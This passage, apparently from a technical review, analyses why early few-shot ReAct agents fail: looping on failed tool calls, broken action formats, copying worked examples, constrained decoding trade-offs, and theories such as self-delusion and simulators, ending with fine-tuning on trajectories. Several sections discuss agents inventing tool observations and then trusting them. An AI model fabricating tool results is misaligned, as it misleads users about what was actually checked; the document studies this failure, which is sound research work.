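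*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied ReAct agents that diagnosed faults in cloud software. About 12% of the tool calls made by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model trained to use tools, repeated earlier ones. An agent can have a good reason to fetch the same data again, such as checking it against a new theory, but the study found no case in which this was productive. In the vast majority of repetitions, the agent retried a failed call without correcting it.

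This looks very similar to the ALFWorld loops, in which the agent kept trying commands that had failed. The feedback may have been different, though. Many of the failed calls had faulty arguments, and software often reports what is wrong with an argument, while the game only reported that nothing had happened. If the agents did receive useful error messages, uninformative feedback cannot be the main cause of the repetition. A better explanation may be that the model did not know the correct call, so its original mistake remained the most probable thing to write. This could also explain the loop with the pepper shaker.

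Jha and colleagues did not measure whether each failed call made the next attempt more probable, so it is unclear whether self-reinforcement was also involved. Repetition was not a reliable sign of failure, since more than half of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs contained repeated steps, as did more than half of its failed runs. Researchers could test whether the old and new loops share a cause by putting one, two or three copies of a failed call in the transcript and measuring the probability of another, as Xu and colleagues did with sentences.

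## Broken formats and copied examples

An agent stuck in a loop usually still writes commands that its harness can parse. But worked examples only make the right format likely, so a model can also write output that the harness can't parse. If each action has a 98% chance of being parseable, the model has an 87% chance of getting through seven steps on HotpotQA without a formatting mistake, but only a 37% chance of getting through 49 turns in ALFWorld. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the format either, because the most probable next token may break it.

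### How a parser handles mistakes

In Yao's code for HotpotQA, the parser takes whatever follows "Action 1:" as the action and lowercases its first letter. The action must then start with "search[", "lookup[" or "finish[" and end with a closing bracket. The table shows how the code handles five common mistakes.

| Mistake | Sample line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No action line | Thought 1: I would look the bridge up. | The harness asks again for the action alone |
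| Two actions in one step | Action 1: Search[Marrowford Bridge], Search[River Ell] | The harness searches for one long, meaningless title |
| Unknown tool | Action 1: Google[Marrowford Bridge] | The observation is "Invalid action", plus the action itself |
| Prose around the command | Action 1: Search[Marrowford Bridge] to find the year | The same "Invalid action" message |
| Object that does not exist | Action 1: Search[Marrowford Bridge opening year] | The observation lists up to five similar titles |

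Asking again should usually work, because the new prompt ends with "Action 1:" and a command follows that label in every worked example. The retry takes an extra call but doesn't use up any of the seven steps. Yao's code counts these retries, but the summary of results published with the code omits the count, so the summary doesn't show how often text-davinci-002 broke the format.

Calling an unknown tool or adding extra prose uses up a step, but the model at least receives an invalid-action error. Writing two actions on one line can do more harm because the parser accepts them as a single action. For example, the harness looks for a page called "Marrowford Bridge], Search[River Ell", and the model receives a message that no such page exists.

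Other parsers are less strict. Willison's harness checks each line against a single pattern, so it ignores prose on other lines, but it would miss an action labelled "action:" in lower case.

In ALFWorld, Yao's harness sends almost any line to the game, which replies "Nothing happens" to commands it cannot carry out. When Bhambri and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it put justifications before its actions or explained why the last one had failed, so it scored zero with every prompt. Some of these runs might have succeeded with a more lenient parser, but the researchers held GPT-4o to the same standard as the other models. Claude 3 Haiku produced no valid actions, even after they added formatting instructions.

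GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku are both instruction-tuned, and their habit of explaining themselves, which is useful in a chat, may have made them worse at this format than a base model would be. Whatever the cause, GPT-4o's score of zero measures how well its output fit the parser and is weak evidence of its ability to plan.

A command that names an object that isn't there is harder to catch because its format is correct. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) describes models on ALFWorld that tried to take an object from the wrong place, then repeated the command until they reached the 50-step limit. The best of the eight models, an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, solved 40% of the tasks.

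### Reporting the error to the model

LangChain's early parser had separate error messages for a missing "Action:" label, a missing "Action Input:" label, and an output that contained both an action and a final answer. The last check is relevant to invented results because many of the models in Gurram's study wrote an action and an answer together.

At first, a missing label stopped the program. In *Improving Resilience of MRKL Agent*, Deepak S V changed one of LangChain's agents to send the error message back to the model, mainly because GPT-3.5 Turbo often left out the labels. According to LangChain's *handle_parsing_errors*, the library's agents still stop with an error by default, but a developer can have them return the error message or a custom one as an observation.

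The wording of the error message probably matters. In *LangChain agent not working*, Ezhilarasan posted the output of an agent that had to calculate 10% of 200. The agent kept producing empty thoughts, and the harness returned "Invalid or incomplete response" after each one until the agent reached its limit. That message doesn't identify the missing part, and each copy adds to a pattern of empty thoughts and errors for the model to continue. Deepak S V's messages include the missing label, which makes the model more likely to write it next.

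LangChain's *How to try to fix errors in output parsing* describes another repair, in which the harness gives the faulty text and the format instructions to a second model. This should work well for a missing bracket, but if the first model left out an argument, the second can only guess it.

### Following the examples too closely

A model can also fail by copying too much of an example. In Huang and colleagues' household planning tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 wrote executable plans 39.4% of the time, about five times as often as the largest GPT-3. But most of the executable plans from small models repeated the example plan regardless of the new task. If the example shows how to relax on a sofa and the task is to get a glass of milk, a copied plan can be executed but doesn't complete the task.

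Huang and colleagues could detect this by comparing each plan with plans that people had written for the same task. They found the longest sequence of steps that appeared in the same order in both, and divided its length by the length of the longer plan. GPT-2 averaged 7.8% and GPT-3 averaged 17.8%. These scores look low partly because many tasks have several good plans, and even two human plans for the same task never scored above 48.9%.

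Larger models can copy details too. Dobrovsky and colleagues first gave their chip-analysis assistant sample ReAct trajectories, but the models often copied irrelevant details from them, such as the identification numbers of old jobs, which corrupted the results. A copied number is hard to notice because it looks like a valid one. The researchers removed the examples and found that clear instructions with background on the field worked better, though they give no figures for the comparison.

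Their models were instruction-tuned, so they could work from a description of the format. A base model relies mostly on the examples to specify the task, and without them it would usually stop behaving as an agent. A developer can vary the names and numbers between examples, which should make any one of them less likely to be copied, but the model still has to infer which parts to keep.

### What ReAct prompts depend on

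Yao and colleagues gave their ALFWorld agent two examples of the same type of task it had to do. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested how much of ReAct's success came from this similarity and how much from the thoughts. They kept Yao's harness and changed only the examples:

- They gathered all the thoughts into a single plan at the start.
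- They replaced the thoughts with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step.
- They replaced the guidance with failed commands and the reply "Nothing happens".
- They swapped 36 names for synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the game kept the original names.
- They used examples of a different type of task.

The table gives success rates from the 2025 version of the study, which added the Act prompt as a comparison. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games and the other two played 60. All four models are instruction-tuned.

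| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, no thoughts | 34.3% | 44% | 70% | 43.3% |
| ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40% | 50% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Failed commands | 43.3% | 47% | 60% | 53.3% |
| Synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10% | 50% |
| One example of another task type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20% | 60% |
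| Both examples of another task type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

The clearest result is in the bottom row, where success collapsed for every model when neither example matched the task, even though the six task types share most of their commands. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to place one object and the task was to place two. The problem also occurs outside ReAct. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when its mismatched examples had all the thoughts at the start.

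Moving the thoughts to the start raised the scores of all three GPT models by 11 to 19 points. This is evidence against interleaving thoughts with actions, but not against written reasoning, since the model still writes a plan before it acts. The result may also depend on the game, since ALFWorld tasks of one type have nearly the same plan every time, whereas on HotpotQA the next search often depends on what the last one found.

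The placebo results only partly support Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the thoughts has little influence on success. Claude 3 Opus's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30%, too large a drop to put down to chance. The differences for the other models were ten points or less and could be noise.

The failed commands are also relevant to loops, because Yao's original examples contained no invalid actions. GPT-4 rose from 26.7% to 60% with failed commands in the examples. However, it reached 70% with the Act prompt, so most of that gain may have come from removing the thoughts. The other three models did 3 to 10 points better with failed commands than with Act, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

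### A defence of interleaved thoughts

PaLM, which consistently did better on ALFWorld with thoughts, was a base model, while Verma and colleagues tested no base models, so both sets of results could be right. Yao and colleagues also used only examples that matched the task, so the collapse with mismatched examples shows how narrow their result is without contradicting it.

Some recent agents benefit from thinking between actions. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes an agent that solved 57.5% of its visual puzzles with a tool for writing down thoughts and 51.75% without it. *DeepTool* (2026) reports better results on all seven of its benchmarks when the model's earlier thoughts stayed in the transcript, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains from the same practice.

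Some evidence points the other way. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all past thoughts raised an agent's average score on 80 tasks from 62.67 to 71.78. The agent could still think before each action, so this result is evidence only against keeping old thoughts. In *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), forcing customer-service agents to write a thought before every step did not consistently help, across models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

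These newer models had far more training than PaLM, so their results are weak evidence about base models. But the original claim for ReAct looks too broad. Interleaved thoughts help some models on some tasks, and the choice of examples in a few-shot prompt can easily matter more.

### Ruling out illegal tokens

Constrained decoding prevents formatting mistakes while the model is writing. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are legal. Before each token, the software sets the probability of every illegal token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of a legal token s as

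P_C(s | earlier text) = P(s | earlier text) / Z

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to all the legal tokens.

Suppose the text ends with "Action 1:" and the grammar allows only the three Wikipedia actions. The probabilities are made up.

| Next token | Model's probability | After the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.45 | 0 |
| "Search" | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| "Google" | 0.15 | 0 |
| "Lookup" | 0.08 | 0.20 |
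| "Finish" | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Z is 0.40, so the software divides each legal token's probability by 0.40. Without the constraint, greedy decoding would have written "I" and started a sentence, but with it, the model writes "Search". The grammar then requires an opening bracket, allows a title, and ends the action at the closing bracket, so the model can't continue past it and invent an observation. Choi and colleagues' household planner used the same idea to stay within its list of skills.

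Rescaling can change which action the model chooses as well as the action's form. Suppose "I" would nearly always have led to "I know the answer, so Finish[1874]". Before rescaling, the model then had a probability of about 0.47 of finishing and 0.30 of searching. After the grammar discards the sentence beginning with "I", searching becomes 15 times as likely as finishing. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains that this kind of distortion grows as Z, the probability the model gives to legal text, falls.

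Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless prove that constrained decoding cannot reduce accuracy if the prompt, the earlier reasoning and the expected format stay the same, and the grammar allows the correct answer. Constrained decoding divides the original probability of a complete legal answer by the Z for each token. No Z is greater than 1, so this can't make the answer less likely. In the example, the probability of starting with "Finish" rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

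The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. If the parser would have rejected the sentence beginning with "I", the grammar does no harm. But if a more lenient parser could have found "Finish[1874]" in that sentence, the grammar has blocked a good answer. The proof also doesn't cover grammars that restrict the reasoning before the answer, and those can help or hurt.

### Valid output and correct output

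Constrained decoding very reliably produces the required format. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with under two billion parameters each on short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. When the prompt only asked for JSON, a common format for structured data, 61.5% of the outputs were valid. When a grammar constrained the decoding, 100% were valid, to the nearest tenth of a percent.

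With a grammar, the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The practical loss was smaller, because many of the correct answers produced without a grammar were in a form that software couldn't use. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

In a test with calendar requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid calls every time with or without the grammar, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. For example, the model booked 180 minutes when the user asked for a 30-minute meeting, and a calendar program would have accepted the call.

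Removing invalid text is unlikely to have caused this drop, since the model wasn't writing any. The grammar may have forced spacing or an order of fields that the model would not have chosen, or the two prompts may have differed. Either explanation would fit the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who tested eleven open models and traced most of the apparent harm from constrained decoding to differences in prompts and formats. When the prompts and formats matched, constrained output was at least as accurate as unconstrained output.

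*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches a different conclusion after measuring the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it with a grammar. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b are trained to reason at length before answering and Llama-3.1-8B is not, which may explain part of the gap. The drop varies too much between models for one figure to be useful, so developers have to measure it on the model they plan to use.

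Letting the model write freely first can recover much of the loss. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* describes a method where the model drafts an answer without a grammar, then rewrites it with one. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.24% to 39.0%. ReAct's format suits this approach because a harness can leave the thought unconstrained and apply the grammar only to the action.

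A grammar can exclude unknown tools and missing brackets, but it can't ensure that the model chooses "Search" over "Lookup" when "Search" is the better choice. In a small game, the grammar could list every object, but the model might still look for the knife on the wrong countertop. For this reason, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the accuracy of values separately from the validity of the format. With a grammar in place, the harness will rarely receive an error message, so a wrong call is more likely to go straight to the tool.

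## Why predicting an actor is not the same as acting

Stop sequences, loop detectors and grammars control what happens to a model's text but don't change how the model predicts it. Some researchers have argued that part of the problem is using predictions as actions at all. A model can predict an expert perfectly and still do badly in the expert's place, because experts often act on information that never appears in the text.

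### The two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A predictor learns from records of many games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

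In these records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The predictor therefore learns to give each box a probability of 1/2, and to give the prize a probability of 1 once a box is open. Both are correct predictions about the expert.

Now suppose a program uses the predictor to play the game. The program draws a box at random from the predicted probabilities, say box 1, adds this choice to the record and requests the next prediction. The predictor again gives the prize a probability of 1, but the true chance is 1/2. The predictor has treated an action drawn from its own predictions as evidence about a hidden fact, an error that Ortega and colleagues call *self-delusion*.

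Bayes' rule shows where the 1 comes from. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the player opens. For an expert who always chooses correctly,

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. Since the prize must be in box 1, the probability of finding it there is

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

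A random choice is just as likely wherever the prize is, so it reveals nothing about θ. Ortega and colleagues write such a choice as do(a = 1), to separate it from a choice that the expert made for a reason. The probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 1/2, and

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The calculation for the expert *conditions* on the action, using it as evidence about its cause. The calculation for the random choice treats the action as an *intervention*, which can affect what happens next but is not evidence about what was already true. For example, you can infer that rain is likely if you see someone leave home with an umbrella, but you learn nothing about the weather if you pick up an umbrella because a coin landed heads.

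More records of the same kind would not help the predictor, because they all show an expert finding the prize. The error would disappear if the records included what the expert knew and the predictor could see the same information before choosing.

### When feedback doesn't correct the mistake

The feedback an agent usually gets on its actions may not correct a false belief. Ortega and colleagues show this with an example of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time, and the other four each pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

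Suppose the predictor starts with no information, picks machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on an ordinary machine as on the best one, which counts against machine 3. But the expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best one, so a predictor that conditions on its own choice also counts that choice in the machine's favour. Putting the two together gives these probabilities:

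| Situation | Probability that machine 3 is the best |
|---|---|
| Before the first round | 20% |
| After the loss, conditioning on the choice | 33% |
| After the loss, treating the choice as an intervention | 8% |

The loss should make machine 3 look worse, but conditioning on the choice makes it look better. In three runs by Ortega and colleagues, a predictor conditioned on its own choices. Machine 1 was the best, but only one run found it. Another settled on machine 2, and the third picked machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds. In three other runs, the predictor treated its past choices as interventions, and all three were mostly choosing machine 1 by the end. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains their results well.

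Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a similar game over 2,000 rounds. In the settings where imitation failed, the learner picked an option at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it was right in only one game out of five. Swamy and colleagues call this repetition "latching" and say it is the same as the self-delusion described by Ortega and colleagues. Engineers had already seen it in self-driving systems that learned from human drivers and then kept repeating their own steering or braking.

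Imitation sometimes succeeded completely and sometimes led to latching, and a small change in how noisy the feedback was, or in how often the expert made mistakes, could determine which happened. Learners did better when the expert was less reliable, which makes sense because an erratic expert's choices are weaker evidence.

Ortega and colleagues add that self-delusion matters little when the observations reveal the hidden fact. Few-shot agents' observations vary a lot in how much they reveal. If an agent searches for Marrowford Bridge and Wikipedia returns the year it opened, the agent is unlikely to keep a false belief about that year. ALFWorld's reply "Nothing happens" doesn't reveal where the pepper shaker is or why the command failed, so a false belief could persist much more easily.

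One proposed remedy is *counterfactual teaching*. The learner acts, and an expert then shows what it would have done in the same situation. The learner's own action stays in the history, but the learner is trained to predict the expert's action. It therefore learns how an expert would continue after a choice that the expert did not make.

Once a learner departs from a recorded demonstration, the recording no longer shows what the expert would do next. Ortega and colleagues describe learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem. A base model's training text and the worked examples in a few-shot prompt are both recordings in this sense.

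### Avoiding a good plan

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem they call *predictor-policy incoherence*, which doesn't require hidden facts about the world. The predictor chooses its next action as though a less capable player would make the later choices.

Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times:

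- Three diamonds always win.
- Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time.
- Any other sequence loses.

The best plan is to choose three diamonds. But suppose the predictor learns from players who choose at random, and a program then uses it to predict a winner's moves. On average, one player in eight chooses three diamonds and wins. Four in eight start with a heart, and two of those win. Two of every three winners therefore start with a heart, and the predictor does the same with probability 2/3.

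Diamonds look risky in the records because most random players who start with one go on to choose a heart and lose. The predictor would always follow a first diamond with two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. But its first prediction reflects what the random players would do next, so it wins two games in three when it could win them all.

Retraining the predictor on its own winning games gradually fixes this. After a first diamond it now always wins, while a first heart still wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on the best plan in any game with a fixed number of moves and a finite number of options, provided the original players had some chance of choosing every option.

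A few-shot prompt has no setting that makes the model predict a successful actor, although examples of successful attempts may have a similar effect. Douglas and colleagues suggest that predictor-policy incoherence could help explain why language models need such carefully written prompts. That's plausible, but none of the common failures of early agents is a clear example of this incoherence.

### Retraining on the model's own attempts

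Douglas and colleagues also tested self-delusion with a game in which a player flips one switch at a time until a padlock opens. The padlock has 15 switches. The correct positions of the first ten are the same in every game, but the correct positions of the last five change. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they flip only the switches that are wrong and always open the padlock within 15 moves.

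Suppose a padlock opens when fifteen switches are in the right positions, and a predictor learns from experts who know the combination. The predictor can learn the right positions for the first ten switches but has no way of knowing the last five. It also learns that whenever an expert flips one of those five, the new position is right. When the predictor chooses the flips itself, it should therefore expect the padlock to open far more often than it will.

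The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the expert games. They then retrained it on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. They measured delusion as the KL divergence between the model's probability that the padlock had opened and the correct probability. This is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases.

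| Training data | Delusion measure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | – | 0.05% |

For scale, a model that assigns a probability of 1 to something with a true chance of 25% scores 1.386. A score of 0.177 corresponds to the same prediction when the true chance is 84%. Retraining therefore removed most of the false confidence.

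However, it barely improved the success rate. A player that never flips a switch twice can try at most 6 of the 32 possible settings of the last five switches, which would open at most 18.75% of the padlocks. Both models scored a little below that. The retrained model may still have played much like an expert, flipping each switch at most once. It may have learned to predict more accurately that this would usually fail, without learning a better strategy.

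In a test of predictor-policy incoherence, a model learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played to win against a random opponent. With a draw counting as half a win, its average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games. But the measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63, so the result doesn't show that lower incoherence caused the improvement.

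These experiments used very small models playing toy games. The tic-tac-toe model had 2.68 million parameters, and PaLM-540B has about 200,000 times as many. The experiments show that both problems can occur and that practice can reduce false confidence, but not how much either problem contributed to the failures of agents built on large base models.

### Simulators and characters

Ordinary text often leaves unstated who is writing and what that person believes. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model can partly infer these facts from the text so far, and that the inference shapes what the model writes next.

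Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had one author, but no article stated its author's type. After training a small neural network on 10,000 articles, Andreas could identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article, with 98% accuracy.

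About a third of the articles the network generated matched each type of author, so it did not have one set of beliefs. Nothing fixed an article's author in advance, and each statement the network happened to write narrowed down who the author could be. Andreas expects large models to work in a similar way. If a model happens to write that rutabagas are sentient, a good prediction of the next sentence has to fit an author who believes that.

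*Simulators* (janus, 2022), an influential essay on the Alignment Forum, compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both people, who have goals, and rocks, which don't. It calls the model a *simulator* and the people and things in its text *simulacra*. An agent's goals belong to a character in the text, and the same model could just as easily continue a story in which that character fails.

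On this view, a ReAct transcript has at least two roles, a researcher who searches and Wikipedia, which returns results. The model can write both, and it invents an observation when it goes on to write Wikipedia's results itself. Nothing in a base model's training discourages this. *Simulators* points out that the model's output never becomes an action with consequences during training, so the model never learns that an action should lead to a response from outside the model.

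In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) prefer to describe a chatbot as playing a role, or more precisely as keeping many possible roles open at once. They illustrate this with 20 questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives consistent answers without settling on one, then names an object that fits them all at the end. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well.

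Regenerating an answer can also help distinguish something the model made up from a false fact it has learned, because made-up answers vary widely while a learned one stays the same. The test would work on invented observations too. With sampling, the opening year of Marrowford Bridge would probably change from one attempt to the next, while the tenth Fibonacci number would almost always be 55. Greedy decoding would not reveal this difference because it produces the same guess every time.

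Twenty questions also shows that a model can reasonably rely on its own earlier text when that text determines the facts. If the chatbot says that its object is an animal, it is one, because nothing outside the conversation determines what the object is. The same is true of a character's hair colour in a story. But the year a real bridge opened doesn't depend on what the model writes. Ortega and colleagues make the same distinction in their box game, where the predictor would be right to expect the prize if opening a box caused it to be there. Continuing a story and using a search engine therefore require different treatment of the model's own words, but a base model processes both tasks as text.

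### Criticism of the simulator view

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) objects that predicting people's writing is a different and harder task than being one of those people. A model that becomes good at it may therefore work very differently from the people it predicts, which is a good reason not to assume that it contains anything like a little researcher. A comment on the post defends calling a model a "simulator" when a program samples from it repeatedly, because that process does produce text that unfolds like the original. On this reading, the word describes the generated text and implies nothing about the model's internal workings. The account of invented observations relies only on this sense of the word.

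A more serious weakness of the simulator view is that it can explain almost any outcome. If an agent finds the knife, the model simulated a competent player, and if it gets stuck, the model simulated a confused one. Unless we can tell in advance which character the model will produce, the simulator view describes the failures without predicting them. Self-delusion is a more useful explanation here because it predicts that errors will be worst when the writer of the original text had information that the model lacks.

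The characters aren't always coherent either. Andreas gives an example from text-davinci-002 in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then says she always made it for them as a child. Shanahan and colleagues warn that their account is about base models, and that the distinction between a simulator and its characters may start to break down after further training.

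### Matching the theories to the failures

A model needs only sequence prediction to invent an observation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a model trained on sequences of actions and observations learns to predict both. Such a model would predict the tool's reply even if it knew every relevant fact, as GPT-3 did in the Fibonacci test. Self-delusion can't be the cause then, because the model has no false belief.

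The term "self-delusion" fits much better when the model later trusts the result it invented. Suppose the model gives 1932 a probability of 0.02 as the year Marrowford Bridge opened, and then writes that year in an invented observation. In the training text, an encyclopedia entry giving 1932 is strong evidence for that year, because its writer had probably checked. Conditioning on the entry might therefore raise the probability to 0.95. But the model wrote this entry without checking anything, so the correct probability is still 0.02. Douglas and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper and then continues as if this were known.

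A stop sequence prevents this only for observations, so a false thought can still mislead the model in the same way. This may have happened in the ALFWorld game about a keychain.

This explanation doesn't fit the evidence perfectly. In the vgel.me experiments, GPT-3 accepted some wildly wrong results but rejected others that were nearly right, which a careful reasoner who trusted the source would not do. GPT-3 may partly have been following a simpler pattern, in which the answer usually repeats the observation.

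Loops are harder to assign to one cause. They look very similar to latching, which self-delusion could explain in a text game. A person who writes a command to take a pepper shaker from the sink has usually seen one there. If the model treats its own command as evidence that the pepper shaker is there, repeating the command makes sense. But simple copying would produce the same behaviour, and language models also repeat random strings of tokens, which don't express a belief.

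*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how a failed action affects the chance that a model repeats it. The tests used six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and tasks such as finding a contact or adding a calendar event. Gumaan compared the probability of a faulty tool call before and after adding that call and its error message to the transcript. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

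To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that did not show whether the call had worked. Most of the increase remained. Across these tasks and a set of programming problems, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect, so misreading the error message can explain only a small part of it.

This is good evidence against the idea that the models loop because they don't understand error messages. It doesn't fully distinguish copying from self-delusion, since under both explanations an earlier call makes the same call more likely. In a further test, the harness replaced the faulty call with a short description of what had gone wrong, and 76% of the effect disappeared. This suggests that the exact wording matters a great deal, which fits copying. But the description changed more than the wording, since it also left out the details of the call and stated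 that the call was not repeatable.

A record of a failed call can encourage a model to copy it, but without the record the model may make the same choice again. This probably explains why Gumaan's result seems to conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-8B repeated a call far more often when the record of it was missing. Gumaan chose faulty calls that the models would rarely have written unprompted. Chen and colleagues looked at calls the agent had already made, so removing the record largely restored the situation in which it had chosen them. Gumaan found the same effect when the models acted freely. Deleting failed attempts multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, the worst result of any harness in the study.

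Format errors can be explained without hidden facts, because worked examples never make the right format certain. Self-delusion could perhaps make these errors last longer, because one badly formatted line in the transcript is evidence that its writer doesn't follow the format. Nobody has shown this for agents, and a model simply copying earlier errors would have the same effect.

### A poor interface or a weak model?

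A more practical explanation is that the interface caused most of the failures. A lot of evidence supports this. For example, Qwen2.5-14B called tools more often with native function calling, and GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld. Gumaan also attributes repeated calls to the harness, and found that a better record of failures helped but an instruction not to repeat them did not.

The interface reading and the prediction theories are largely compatible. A base model can't distinguish an observation written by Wikipedia from the same words written by the model itself unless the harness marks the source. Better labels might therefore solve much of the problem, if the model has learned enough from its training text to use them.

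Another possibility is that the early models were too weak. With the smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct did worse than answering directly, and in each model family Gumaan tested, the larger model was less likely to repeat a failed call. Extending Gumaan's trend suggests this tendency would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out. Gumaan warns against relying on the estimate, and none of the six models tested was a base model.

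Model size alone doesn't explain invented results well. In Gurram's study, Qwen2.5-14B fabricated results far more often than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Douglas and colleagues' argument also doesn't depend on size, because the predictor in the box game is already perfect on its training data. A larger model could still do better if it had learned more facts or could detect that a passage was a guess.

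Researchers could help separate these explanations by testing base models of different sizes trained on the same text. They could give each model the same few-shot prompt without a stop sequence and measure how likely it is to write an observation after an action. If the cause is weakness, this should become rarer in larger models. If the cause is sequence prediction, it should stay common or even increase, because better predictors learn the format more reliably.

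Researchers could test for self-delusion by asking about invented places, such as Marrowford Bridge, that no model can know about. They would record the probability the model gives each possible opening year, let it write an observation, and then measure how much the probability of the year it wrote has risen. If that probability jumps from 0.02 to nearly 1 even in the largest models, the error is not explained by models being too weak. The researchers could then repeat the test with the observation labeled as a guess. If the model's confidence were much lower, that would show that changing the interface could correct much of the error without further training.

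Loops need a separate test, in which the transcript describes the same failed command in different words. The new wording should make repetition much less likely if the model is mostly copying, but should make little difference if the model has taken the command as evidence that the pepper shaker is in the sink.

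## How training changed the model's part in the loop

Researchers soon began to train models on the agent loop, which could change what the models were likely to write after an action. At first the models learned to imitate recorded trajectories. Later they ran searches or code during training and received a reward based on the result.

### Imitating successful trajectories

Writing thousands of trajectories by hand would have taken too long, so Yao and colleagues had ReAct generate them. They kept 3,000 that ended in the right answer and trained two smaller PaLM models to reproduce the thoughts, actions and observations from the question alone. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method they had tried on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every method they compared on PaLM-540B.

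A right answer doesn't guarantee a sound trajectory. If hallucinations were as common in the 3,000 training trajectories as in the correct answers that Yao and colleagues labelled by hand, about 180 of the trajectories contained one.

Fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought worked much worse than fine-tuning on ReAct trajectories. Yao and colleagues suggest that it mainly teaches a model to memorize facts, while trajectories teach it how to look them up. This is plausible, although the ReAct models also had to reproduce the text Wikipedia returned, which is partly memorization too.

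In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) tried the same approach with other models. They collected 500 successful HotpotQA trajectories from GPT-4, which used a Google search tool, and used them to train models that already had chat or instruction tuning.

| Model | Few-shot ReAct prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4% | 39.2% |

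The fine-tuned models no longer needed worked examples in the prompt. This cut GPT-3.5's time per question from 9.0 seconds to 2.7.

The Llama models couldn't learn even the ReAct format from 100 or 200 trajectories, but they could from 500. PaLM-540B had picked up the format from six examples in a prompt. Smaller models evidently needed far more demonstrations, even with fine-tuning.

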